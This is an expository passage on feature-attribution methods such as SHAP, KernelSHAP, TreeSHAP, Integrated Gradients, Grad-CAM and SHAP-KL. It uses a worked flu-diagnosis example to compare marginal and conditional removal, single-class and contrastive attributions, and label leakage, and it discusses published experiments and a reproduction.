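Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so their general-purpose algorithms treat the features as independent and use marginal averages instead. Researchers later disagreed about whether this shortcut is a defect.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the shortcut, the marginal average, is correct and that the definition, which uses the conditional average, is wrong. They distinguish a real person's features from the program's inputs, and hold that an attribution concerns how the inputs cause the output, regardless of what causes a real feature such as a cough. To study that effect, an experimenter would set some inputs by hand and leave the others at their usual distribution. The average output of this experiment is the marginal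 average. In a model that returns the first of two identical features, conditional removal also gives credit to the second, which they consider a plain error. They warn against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain why this error is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives zero credit to a feature with no effect. The axioms apply to v and not directly to the model. Under conditional removal, v also depends on the data, so a feature can change v even if the model doesn't use it. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features. The model used only three, but conditional removal still gave credit to the others.

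They also found that conditional averages computed directly from the training data are sensitive to small changes in that data. If nobody else shares any of a patient's exact values, knowing any one feature identifies that patient, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Averaging over similar patients helps, but it requires choosing how similar they must be.

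Frye and colleagues defend conditional removal. Their main objection to marginal removal is that it combines feature values from different people, which can produce inputs that never occur. At the clinic above, it would run the classifier on patients who cough without sneezing, although no such patient exists. A model learns nothing about such inputs in training, and a neural network's output on them may be erratic.

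To measure how often this makes explanations wrong, they generated data in which 20 features normally agree, apart from some noise, but the first five disagree with the rest in 1% of cases. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. An explanation counted as correct only if those five features had the five largest attributions. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The error rate was far lower with conditional removal. The test checks explanations against how the data were generated, which is not quite the same as how the model decided. Still, the model's outputs on the spliced inputs support the objection, since splicing had made ordinary cases look like outliers.

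In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the marginal attribution for sex fell to zero, while the conditional attributions for the two networks stayed similar. Zero may accurately describe how the adjusted network uses its sex input, but it could mislead an auditor looking for unequal treatment, because other features can carry the same information.

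Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional removal a "catch-22". In their example, a model's third feature is always the product of the first two, and marginal removal breaks this relation in nearly every sample. Other researchers have exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real people's data but not on the samples that SHAP generates. Conditional removal requires a separate distribution for every subset of features, and the explainer has to model relationships that the classifier may never have learned.

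Conditional attributions also depend on which features the explainer chooses to list. For example, suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the output is 0.75 above average and each feature gets 0.375. Listing an exact copy of the second feature leaves the predictions unchanged but shifts the credit. Under the formulas of Kumar and colleagues, the first feature's share rises to 0.417, and the second and its copy get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together, so the two original features no longer look equally important.

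Chen and colleagues recommend marginal removal for finding out which inputs a model's function uses, as in debugging, and conditional removal for finding out which information its predictions reflect. In one case they cite, a model that predicted mortality did not use body mass index, but conditional removal gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. That attribution is unfaithful as a description of the model's inputs, but it may accurately describe what body mass index reveals about the prediction. Readers need to know the removal rule to tell which of these an attribution describes.

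### KernelSHAP

Because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, computing exact Shapley values for an arbitrary model soon becomes impractical. Most software therefore estimates them.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is LIME's regression with a different kernel. They proved that a linear surrogate fitted to all the subsets has the Shapley values as its coefficients if there is no limit on the number of features and each subset has the weight

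π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly at both ends. This constraint is what gives KernelSHAP the sum completeness that LIME lacks.

For three features, the other six subsets all have the same weight. The patient's surrogate is 0.333 + 0.437 × fever + 0.168 × cough − 0.335 × sneezing. It matches the classifier exactly for the patient and the baseline, but it can be inaccurate for other inputs. For someone who only sneezes, it predicts an impossible flu probability of −0.002, while the classifier predicts 0.063.

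The Shapley kernel is also "local" in a different sense from LIME's. With ten features, it weights each subset of one or nine features 70 times as heavily as a subset of five. Inputs close to the baseline therefore matter as much as inputs close to the original, whereas LIME's kernel favours inputs near the original. A Shapley attribution concerns one prediction, but it describes how the classifier's output changes between the baseline and the input rather than how the classifier behaves around that input.

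KernelSHAP draws a random sample of subsets, so its results vary between runs. With marginal removal, a limited sample of background data adds further error. Chen and colleagues compared several estimators on tree-based models whose exact Shapley values they could compute. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled subset with its complement converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, the best estimators drew more samples for the features whose contributions vary most. Adding 100 useless features to the smallest dataset slowed convergence, though least for these adaptive estimators.

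Checking the sum of the attributions does not reveal sampling error. KernelSHAP forces its attributions to add up to the correct total, however few subsets it samples. Estimators that average over randomly chosen orders also always match the total. For the patient, a single order gives the correct total of 0.270 but could put cough anywhere from 0.075 to 0.241. Other estimators produce attributions that don't initially add up to the total, and users can correct this by spreading the gap evenly over the features. According to Chen and colleagues, this correction brings the list as a whole closer to the true Shapley values but leaves the differences between features unchanged.

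### TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP

The structure of a decision tree makes an exact calculation feasible. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate their algorithm, TreeSHAP, with a tree that outputs a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A quarter of the training patients fall into each of the four combinations, so the average output is 20. Given only that a patient has a fever, the algorithm follows the fever branch and averages the outputs with and without a cough, weighted by the number of training patients on each side. This gives 40. Given only the cough, the result is also 40. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom therefore adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so each is assigned the average, 30.

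A second tree adds 10 to the risk of anyone who coughs. TreeSHAP then gives 35 to cough and 30 to fever. An older method, Saabas, considers only the order in which the tree splits on the features. This tree splits on cough first, so Saabas gives cough 25 and fever 40, although cough now has the larger effect.

TreeSHAP tracks the proportion of feature subsets that would reach each leaf, so it doesn't have to go through the subsets one by one. For T trees with at most L leaves, depth D and M features, this reduces the running time from the order of T·L·2^M to T·L·D². Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from a model of 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

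The algorithm just described, now called path-dependent TreeSHAP, is exact only in the sense that it has no sampling noise. It estimates conditional averages from the counts of training patients in the tree, and Chen and colleagues classify it as biased because those counts reproduce the true conditional averages only imperfectly. When Frye and colleagues applied it to a random forest, its results roughly followed the marginal attributions rather than the conditional ones. A later variant, interventional TreeSHAP, computes marginal attributions exactly for a chosen set of background data.

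For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which combines Shapley values from the network's components. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the result can depend on how a network arranges its arithmetic. In the earlier example of a product of three features, suppose each feature equals 1 and has a baseline of 0. If the network multiplies the first two features and then the third, Deep SHAP gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies the last two first, Deep SHAP gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The two networks always produce the same outputs, and the exact Shapley value gives each feature 1/3.

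### Estimators of 2025 and 2026

Most recent estimators, as *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes them, score a sample of subsets with the classifier, fit a surrogate to those scores, and report the surrogate's Shapley values. The surrogate must have a form that makes these values easy to compute. KernelSHAP does the same with a linear surrogate. Its estimates approach the true Shapley values as the sample grows to include every subset, but a badly chosen surrogate of another kind can remain wrong even with unlimited samples.

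Leverage SHAP (2025) keeps KernelSHAP's regression but draws subsets according to their leverage, a measure of how strongly each one can influence the fit. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives how many samples are enough for the leading term of the error to dominate. This number grows like n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n log² n for Leverage SHAP. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds products of features to the surrogate so that it can represent interactions. Its estimates were more accurate than KernelSHAP's in the paper's experiments, and they also approach the true values as the sample grows.

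*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) uses a more flexible learned model and corrects for its errors with further sampling, so the remaining noise depends on how well the model fits. *Verified SHAP* (2026) tested this dependence by computing exact values for neural networks on datasets where that had been infeasible. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP on these datasets, while the regression-adjusted method with trees as its learned model performed well on some and poorly on others. Estimators may therefore rank differently on neural networks than on tree-based classifiers.

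Other work changes how subsets are sampled. Most schemes fix their sampling rule before computing any scores, and distinguish subsets only by size. *ShapleyOG* (2026) uses the scores computed so far to choose which subsets to sample next. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) never draws the same subset twice. Its method was about as accurate as an improved KernelSHAP in existing software, but also lets users estimate the uncertainty in each attribution.

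All these estimators take v as given. More samples can bring an attribution closer to the Shapley values for the chosen baseline, removal rule and scale, but they can't correct a poor choice of any of the three.

### What a correct sum guarantees

Sum completeness is an accounting identity. It guarantees that the attributions explain the whole change in the chosen score, but not that each share is right. All the following lists account exactly for the rise in the patient's flu probability:

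| Way of dividing the credit | Fever | Cough | Sneezing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.437 | 0.168 | −0.335 | 0.270 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.547 | 0.211 | −0.488 | 0.270 |
| One order (fever, cough, sneezing) | 0.510 | 0.075 | −0.315 | 0.270 |
| Equal shares | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.270 |

The last list is unfaithful because it counts sneezing as evidence for flu. A reader can reject it only by checking how sneezing affects the classifier's output.

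The other axioms narrow the choice, but the resulting shares are not always informative. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies several independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is missing, the average output is zero, so the Shapley value divides the output equally. With inputs of 1, 1 and 100, each feature gets a third of the credit. This division is fair because all three features are indispensable, but it hides the difference in their sizes. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which even exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

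Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that making attributions add up to a meaningful total is a different goal from describing how a model responds to changes in its input.

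## What an attribution for one class leaves out

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and most saliency maps (heatmaps over the pixels of an image) divide up the score of one class at a time. LIME does too, fitting a separate surrogate for each class. Users often see only the attribution for the predicted class.

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that any rule satisfying all four Shapley axioms must divide each output of a model separately. Suppose a group of features adds a fixed amount to the flu score and a fixed amount to the cold score, but only when every feature in the group is present. The dummy axiom gives nothing to features outside the group, symmetry gives those inside it identical shares, and efficiency makes each share an equal fraction of both amounts. Any dependence of the scores on which features are present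 can be written as a sum of such cases, with negative amounts allowed, so additivity settles all other cases. The cold score therefore cannot affect the attribution for flu.

A joint attribution has to drop an axiom or change the axiom's meaning. Noé and colleagues change the meaning, with a version of the Shapley value that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity under a kind of addition designed for lists of probabilities.

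### What the other classes gain and lose

On the probability scale, the attributions for different classes constrain one another. These are the patient's Shapley values for all three diagnoses, again with the symptom-free baseline:

| Class | Fever | Cough | Sneezing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.437 | 0.168 | −0.335 | 0.270 |
| Cold | −0.235 | 0.017 | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| Allergy | −0.203 | −0.185 | 0.085 | −0.303 |

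Apart from rounding, every column sums to zero. Whichever symptoms are present, the three probabilities sum to one. By additivity, a symptom's three attributions must add up to its attribution for that total:

φ_i(v_flu) + φ_i(v_cold) + φ_i(v_allergy) = φ_i(v_flu + v_cold + v_allergy) = φ_i(1) = 0

The last step uses the dummy axiom, since the class probabilities always sum to one and adding a symptom never changes that total. The result holds for both marginal and conditional removal, because averages of probabilities still sum to one. It also holds for LIME if the surrogates for all the classes use the same samples and features, but selecting features separately for each class can make it fail.

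With two classes, the attribution for one determines the attribution for the other, but with three or more, the attribution for the predicted class determines only the combined total for the rest. A doctor who reads the flu attribution learns that sneezing lowers the flu probability by 0.335, but not that about three quarters of this is added to the probability of a cold. The doctor also learns that cough raises the flu probability by 0.168, but not that all of this is taken from the probability of allergy, or that cough also slightly raises the probability of a cold.

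### The same predictions from different logits

The logits have no such constraint, and their attributions have a different problem. Suppose someone adds the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit. The softmax cancels it:

exp(z_c + g) / Σ exp(z_k + g) = e^g exp(z_c) / [e^g Σ exp(z_k)] = p_c

The probabilities stay the same for every possible input, but by additivity every single-class attribution changes by the attribution of g. In the example, adding 3 × sneezing to all three logits turns sneezing from irrelevant to flu into the strongest evidence for it:

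| Added to every logit | Flu logit | Fever | Cough | Sneezing | Flu probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 60.4% |
| 3 × sneezing | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 60.4% |
| −2 × fever | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 60.4% |

Each list accurately describes its model's flu logit. But a user who sees only the probabilities can't tell the three models apart, and could receive any of the three explanations for the same diagnosis. Wang and Wang (2022) make this argument for linear models in *Why Not Other Classes?* and conclude that a single logit is the wrong thing to explain when a user asks why the model chose a class.

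The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every version. A penalty on large weights favors one version, but on a basis unrelated to the predictions. In the example, the version with the smallest sum of squared weights would give sneezing −1.33 for flu.

The same thing happens in class activation mapping, a common heatmap method for image classifiers. It adds up the network's internal feature maps, each weighted by its connection to the chosen class. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to one feature map's weight for every class leaves the probabilities unchanged but brightens the heatmap wherever that feature is active. Subtracting a large enough constant from all the weights makes positive contributions negative. Many versions of the method display only positive values, so the highlighted region can disappear while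 the prediction stays the same.

Oh and Noh address this by attaching a second output layer, training it to judge each class separately, and drawing the heatmap from it. This improved most but not all of their fidelity scores. With the basic mapping method on one network trained on photographs of cars, the loss of confidence when the classifier saw only the highlighted regions worsened from 31% to 44%. The new layer also plays no part in the prediction, so its heatmap describes a different function from the one that chose the class.

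### Evidence that disappears from view

With the original logits, an exact attribution of the flu logit assigns zero to sneezing, even though sneezing accounts for most of the model's uncertainty about flu. A reader shown only fever and cough would picture a patient for whom the model's probability of flu is 92%. With sneezing included, the probability is 60%.

An attribution for the probability of flu gives sneezing a negative value, but many displays, including LIME's default for images, leave out negative values. A reader would then see only fever and cough.

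Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, describe a photograph of a screwdriver to which GoogleNet gave probabilities of 49% for screwdriver and 38% for syringe. They made a heatmap for each class with Grad-CAM, which weights a network's feature maps by how strongly the class score responds to them. A user who saw only the screwdriver heatmap would have no reason to suspect that syringe was a close second. Adding the syringe heatmap would reveal this, but the two heatmaps are so similar that, as Xie and colleagues point out, someone given the heatmaps and labels separately could hardly match them. Both heatmaps locate the object, but neither shows why the network favoured screwdriver over syringe. The same problem arose with a second screwdriver photograph, to which GoogleNet gave 50% for syringe and 38% for screwdriver.

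A feature can also support the class being explained while supporting its competitor more. Wang and Wang used a photograph of a black-footed albatross that a network labelled as a northern fulmar, with probabilities of 73.1% for fulmar and 22.1% for albatross. When they blurred the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as evidence against albatross, the albatross probability fell to 1.3% instead of rising. Most of the remaining pixels showed the bird, which supported both species but favoured the fulmar. Methods that contrast classes directly try to separate out such shared evidence.

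### Leaking the true label

In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call an attribution method class-dependent if its attribution changes with the class it explains, as with LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. They take the highest-scoring features as the explanation and ask how likely the label is given only those features' values.

Their first lemma concerns explanations of the true label, which researchers can produce when outcomes are on record. The proof uses two features. The first can take any value from 0 to 1, the second is always 0.5, and the label is 1 with a probability equal to their average. When the first feature is 0.2, for example, label 1 has a probability of 35%. If the label is 1, the method shows only the second feature, and a reader who doesn't know the first would estimate 50% for label 1. If the label is 0, the method shows the first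 feature, and the reader would correctly estimate 65% for label 0.

This method never makes the true label look less likely than it should, and sometimes makes it look more likely. One feature therefore seems to predict the label better than both features together. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage, because the choice of features carries information about the label that the input does not contain.

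The second lemma shows that a method that uses only the input cannot leak the label in this sense, because processing the input cannot add information about the label. The selected features therefore cannot, on average over the data, give the true label a higher log-probability than the full set of features does.

### Overconfidence in the predicted class

In ordinary use, nobody knows the true label, and the method explains the predicted class. The model computes its prediction from the input, so the second lemma applies and the true label does not leak on average. The third lemma shows that the explanation can still make the *predicted* class look too likely for particular inputs.

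Its proof uses an example with two features, each 0 or 1. The predicted class has a probability of 100% if the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, and 50% otherwise. The first feature is 1 in 80% of cases and the second is 1 in 50%. When both are 1, the method shows only the first feature. Half of the inputs whose first feature is 1 have a probability of 100% and the other half have 50%, so a reader would estimate 75%, but the correct probability is 50%.

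Jethani and colleagues illustrate both problems with imagined hospital cases. In the first, a model predicts a 55% chance of readmission from a discharge summary that contains the phrase "pt denies chest pain". An explanation that drops the word "denies" could make the chance look like 80%. In the second, a model predicts a 52% risk of death, and a clinician starting a shift has time to read only the highlighted parts of the patient's notes. If the highlights come from an attribution for death, the clinician may miss the passages that point towards survival, which could also matter for the patient's care.

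The third lemma on its own is a weak argument against class-dependent methods. A probability based on some of the features is an average over all inputs that share them, so it will usually be too high for some of those inputs, however the features were chosen. In the proof's example, a rule that always showed the first feature would produce the same 75%. Class-dependent methods have a more specific problem with the direction of the error, because they rank features by their support for one class and so put the evidence for its competitors at the bottom of the list. The patient's flu attribution on the probability scale does this, with fever and cough as the top two features, which together imply a probability of 92%.

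### SHAP-KL

As an alternative, Jethani and colleagues propose distribution-aware methods, which produce one attribution for the whole set of class probabilities. These methods favour features that, on their own, would give probabilities close to those from the full input. SHAP-KL does this with Shapley values. It replaces the class score with

v(S) = −Σ p_c ln(p_c / p_c,S)

where p_c is the probability of class c given all the features and p_c,S is its probability given only those in S. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the "KL" in the name), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A feature gets credit for bringing the probabilities closer to their final values. The paper obtains p_c,S from a separate model trained on inputs with random features masked. For the patient, the symptom-free baseline can serve instead:

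| Symptoms kept | Flu | Cold | Allergy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.321 |
| Fever | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.215 |
| Cough | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% | 0.020 |
| Sneezing | 6.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 1.188 |
| Fever and cough | 91.8% | 7.5% | 0.6% | 0.373 |
| Fever and sneezing | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | 0.114 |
| Cough and sneezing | 15.4% | 69.1% | 15.4% | 0.542 |
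| All three | 60.4% | 36.6% | 3.0% | 0 |

The resulting attributions are 0.336 for fever, 0.220 for cough and −0.235 for sneezing, which add up to the initial divergence of 0.321. They depend on all three classes, and adding the same function to every logit does not change them.

The top two features are still fever and cough, the pair that makes flu look 92% likely. By SHAP-KL's own measure, that pair scores worse than no symptoms at all, and the best pair is fever and sneezing. Sneezing ranks last because a Shapley value averages over all subsets, and sneezing on its own makes flu look much less likely. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP-KL does not directly optimize the short lists that people read, and that no single ranking can always give the best list of every length. For this patient, for example, the best single symptom is cough, which is not in the best pair.

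SHAP-KL also omits information that a single-class attribution provides. A positive SHAP-KL value for cough means that cough helps recover the model's probabilities, but it doesn't show which diagnosis cough supports.

### Results on three clinical datasets

To compare methods, Jethani and colleagues ranked the features of each test input, kept the top n%, masked the rest and recorded the log-probability of the true label. They plotted this against n as an inclusion curve and used the area under the curve as the score. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. They used a single evaluation model, trained on random masks, for all the methods, because a model retrained for each method could have inferred the label from the positions of the masked features.

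The three tasks were detecting a heart conduction fault in electrocardiograms, grading diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and using discharge summaries to predict readmission within 30 days. The test sets contained 2,163 electrocardiograms, 2,500 photographs and 584 summaries.

When the class-dependent methods explained the true label, many scored higher with some of the features than with all of them, on all three datasets. Leakage could produce this result, but so could an evaluation model that is more accurate on short inputs. SHAP-KL and a faster version, FastSHAP-KL, provide a check because the second lemma shows that they can have no real advantage over the full input. They scored slightly higher than the full input in two cases, by less than the class-dependent methods did. Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage caused most of the excess. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath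 (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, later cited the retinal experiment as one in which errors in the evaluation model made partial inputs score higher than full ones. Ranganath co-wrote both papers. The retinal results are therefore weaker evidence of leakage than they first appeared.

The second comparison used the predicted class, as in practice. The most informative pairs are SHAP-S with SHAP-KL and FastSHAP with FastSHAP-KL, since the main difference within each pair is whether the method explains one class or the whole distribution:

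| Task | SHAP-S (one class) | SHAP-KL (all classes) | FastSHAP (one class) | FastSHAP-KL (all classes) | Best of all ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | −0.095 | −0.073 | −0.088 | −0.075 | REAL-X, −0.068 |
| Retinal photographs | −1.623 | −1.596 | −1.851 | −1.400 | FastSHAP-KL, −1.400 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.614 | −0.618 | −0.627 | −0.634 | LIME and SHAP-S, −0.614 |

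The distribution-aware versions did better on the first two tasks and slightly worse on the third. For the retinal photographs, the difference between SHAP-S and SHAP-KL was within the margin of error, but the difference between the fast versions was large. Grad-CAM, a class-dependent method, ranked second of the ten methods on the electrocardiograms, with a score of −0.069. In another test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 36% and 23% for the correct class.

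Jethani and colleagues also prove that, without access to the true label, the method with the best possible score is distribution-aware. The mixed results therefore count more against the particular methods they tested than against the distribution-aware approach. Two of the three tasks also have only two classes, where an attribution for one class already contains the attribution for the other, so they are a limited test of what happens when several classes compete.

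Jethani and colleagues accept single-class attributions for some uses. A chemist looking for molecules that stop a bacterium from growing, for example, wants to know what raises the score for that outcome, and would explain the same class for every molecule. For other uses, they advise reading the attributions for all classes, but concede that combining them may be an unrealistic burden.

### Selections that encode the label

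Explaining all the classes at once does not remove another way for a selection to mislead. Puli and colleagues consider a method that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a common cold is likely. Neither feature has anything to do with the diagnosis, yet anyone who knew the rule could read off the answer from which one appeared. They say that such an explanation *encodes* the label, and define encoding by the condition

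P(label | values shown, these features selected) ≠ P(label | values shown)

Their definition also covers shortened lists from LIME or SHAP. These methods rank features using all the feature values, so features left off the list can influence which ones appear on it.

REAL-X, the distribution-aware method with the best electrocardiogram score, turned out to encode. In one of Puli and colleagues' tests, each image had four patches, two with animals and two with colours. The colour determined which animal counted towards the label. REAL-X could select only one patch, and it always selected the animal that counted. That choice depended on the colour, which the explanation never showed. A user would see a picture of a dog but not why it counted and the other animal did not.

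Language models can also omit relevant text when they select the words behind their own answers. Puli and colleagues tested Llama 3 on short reviews of films, each with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two. The researchers told the model to select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective did so.

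In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) derive an exact condition for avoiding leakage: the probability of selecting a set of features may depend only on the values of those features, not on the label or on any feature left out. They tested four existing methods, including REAL-X, on a problem with ten binary features for which they could closely approximate the best accuracy possible without leakage. All four methods exceeded that accuracy, and one of them, TabNet, predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten.

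SUWR, the method Oosterhuis and colleagues propose, reveals features step by step and bases each choice only on the values already revealed. No values have been revealed at the first step, so the first choice follows the same rule for every input. They prove that part of this restriction is unavoidable. If features can occur in any combination and an explanation may show only one feature, a method that never leaks information through its choice of features cannot adapt that choice to the input.

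## Attributions that compare the competing classes

The simplest way to bring a competing class into an attribution is to explain the difference between two logits. This requires no new method, because the difference between two class scores is itself a score. For flu and cold in the diagnostic example, it is

flu − cold = 2 × fever + 0.5 × cough − 2 × sneezing

With the symptom-free patient as the baseline, fever gets +2, cough +0.5 and sneezing −2. These add up to 0.5, the log-odds of flu against a cold, ln(60.4 / 36.6). Sneezing got zero in the attribution for the flu logit, but here it counts against flu as strongly as fever counts for it. Cough goes from tied for largest to smallest in magnitude, because it supports a cold nearly as much as it supports flu.

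Adding the same function g to every logit has no effect on this attribution:

(z_flu + g) − (z_cold + g) = z_flu − z_cold

The three models in the previous section that gave identical probabilities but different attributions for flu therefore all have the same contrastive attribution. Oh and Noh trained a second output layer to remove that ambiguity, but subtraction removes it without changing the model.

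### Shared evidence

A small difference can hide a lot of evidence. Cough's +0.5 could mean that cough barely matters to either diagnosis, or that it matters a great deal to both. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, separate these cases by splitting each contribution into its effect through the target class and its effect through the contrast class:

| Symptom | Through the flu logit | Through the cold logit | Flu against cold |
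|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Cough | +2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Sneezing | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Cough is evidence for both classes, while fever and sneezing each affect only one class's logit. If flu were compared with allergy instead, fever would affect both logits, raising flu's by 2 and lowering allergy's by 1.

Visser and colleagues apply this to image classifiers, and assign credit to concepts instead of pixels. A concept is a visual pattern that recurs across images, represented as a direction in the network's internal activations. They extract ten concepts for each class and use Integrated Gradients to divide the logit difference among them. When they compared beagles with English foxhounds, which the network often confuses, one concept that the usual ranking treats as evidence for beagle favoured the foxhound. Several others strongly raised both logits, so their effects partly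 cancelled out in the difference. More of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle when the comparison was with the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confuses with beagles less often.

Interpreting some concepts as shared, "dog-like" evidence is less reliable than interpreting the totals, because adding the same function to every logit changes the two halves of a contribution but not their sum. For example, adding 3 × sneezing would change sneezing's halves from 0 and −2 to +3 and −5. Sneezing would then look like strong shared evidence, even though the model's probabilities would be exactly the same.

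To test the totals, Visser and colleagues deleted the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the logit difference in the predicted direction more than deleting random concepts did. Their ranking also did better than the usual single-class ranking, mainly for concepts that favoured the contrast class. They advise against relying on the exact sizes of the contributions, because the concepts reproduce the network's activations only approximately. The concepts also come from images of the target class, so a feature that only foxhounds have may not be among them.

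### Weighing all the competitors

The difference between flu and cold ignores allergy altogether. It would be the same if the model gave allergy a probability of 99% and split the rest between the other two in the same ratio. Wang and Wang therefore subtract a weighted average of the attributions for all the other classes:

contrast_i = a_i(t) − Σ α_s a_i(s), with α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t)

Here a_i(c) is feature i's attribution for the logit of class c, t is the target class, and the sum runs over the other classes s. The weight α_s is class s's share of the probability not assigned to the target class. For the patient, cold has a weight of 92% and allergy 8%.

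Earlier work had used two simpler contrasts. The mean contrast gives every other class the same weight, and the max contrast uses only the strongest competitor. The patient's results are:

| Score explained | Fever | Cough | Sneezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu logit alone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean contrast | 2.50 | 1.25 | −2 |
| Max contrast (flu against cold) | 2 | 0.50 | −2 |
| Weighted contrast | 2.08 | 0.61 | −2 |

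The mean contrast gives allergy as much influence as the cold, although the model assigns allergy a very low probability. With 200 species of bird, Wang and Wang found that the mean contrast's heatmaps looked almost the same as those for a single logit, because each competitor gets a weight of only 1/199. The max contrast leaves out the third class. In one photograph, only the weighted contrast showed that the bird's head supported the third-placed class, shiny cowbird, even more than the top prediction, groove-billed ani.

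The weights come from the derivative of the softmax function. Raising the target's logit raises its probability, and raising any other logit lowers it:

∂p_t/∂z_t = p_t (1 − p_t)

∂p_t/∂z_s = −p_t p_s

By the chain rule, the effect of feature i on the target's probability is then

∂p_t/∂x_i = p_t (1 − p_t) ∂z_t/∂x_i − Σ p_t p_s ∂z_s/∂x_i = p_t (1 − p_t) [ ∂z_t/∂x_i − Σ α_s ∂z_s/∂x_i ]

The expression in square brackets is the weighted contrast of the gradients, and the factor in front of it is the same for every feature. A gradient method therefore gives the weighted contrast, apart from its scale, when it explains the probability instead of the logit. This takes one backward pass, whereas explaining every logit separately takes one per class. For the patient, the common factor is 0.239, so the gradients of the flu probability are 0.497, 0.147 and −0.478.

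The equivalence holds for methods that use the gradient at the input, and for Grad-CAM if it keeps negative values. It is only approximate for Integrated Gradients, because the weights change along the path from the baseline, where cold and allergy each have a weight of 50%. Integrated Gradients therefore added noticeably more for the patient's fever (0.547) than it subtracted for sneezing (0.488), although the two gradients at the patient's input are nearly equal in size.

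### What a reproduction confirmed

Wang and Wang tested their contrast on networks trained to recognise birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They chose images for which the runner-up had a probability above 10%, and blurred either the pixels that counted for a class or those that counted against it. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the bird experiment with their own code. These are the results for the runner-up with Grad-CAM, as its share of the top two classes' combined probability:

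| Pixels kept | Heatmap for | Wang and Wang | Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 29.0% | 28.8% |
| Those for the runner-up | Its logit | 40.6% | 46.1% |
| Those for the runner-up | Weighted contrast | 77.6% | 75.9% |
| Those against the runner-up | Its logit | 41.8% | 40.2% |
| Those against the runner-up | Weighted contrast | 13.7% | 19.9% |

The single-class heatmap fails in the fourth row. Keeping only the pixels it marked as counting against the runner-up made the runner-up more likely in both sets of results.

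The heatmaps did not reproduce. In the new versions, the areas that counted against a class were much larger than in the originals. Eriksson and colleagues thought the maps had been drawn differently, but could not confirm this because the original paper does not describe its procedure. Another experiment changed every pixel slightly in the direction the explanation indicated, and they found an error in its equation. The original paper gave the limit for these changes as 0.001, but Wang and Wang told them it had been 0.003. With those corrections, the main result held. Changes guided by the weighted or max contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy, while changes guided by the single logit or the mean contrast raised the logit.

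Eriksson and colleagues point out that this result is hardly surprising. A method that follows the gradient of the probability should raise the probability more than one that follows the gradient of the logit. The experiments confirm that the two explanations describe different quantities, but a user still has to decide which quantity matters. The original Grad-CAM paper had already mentioned explaining the probability.

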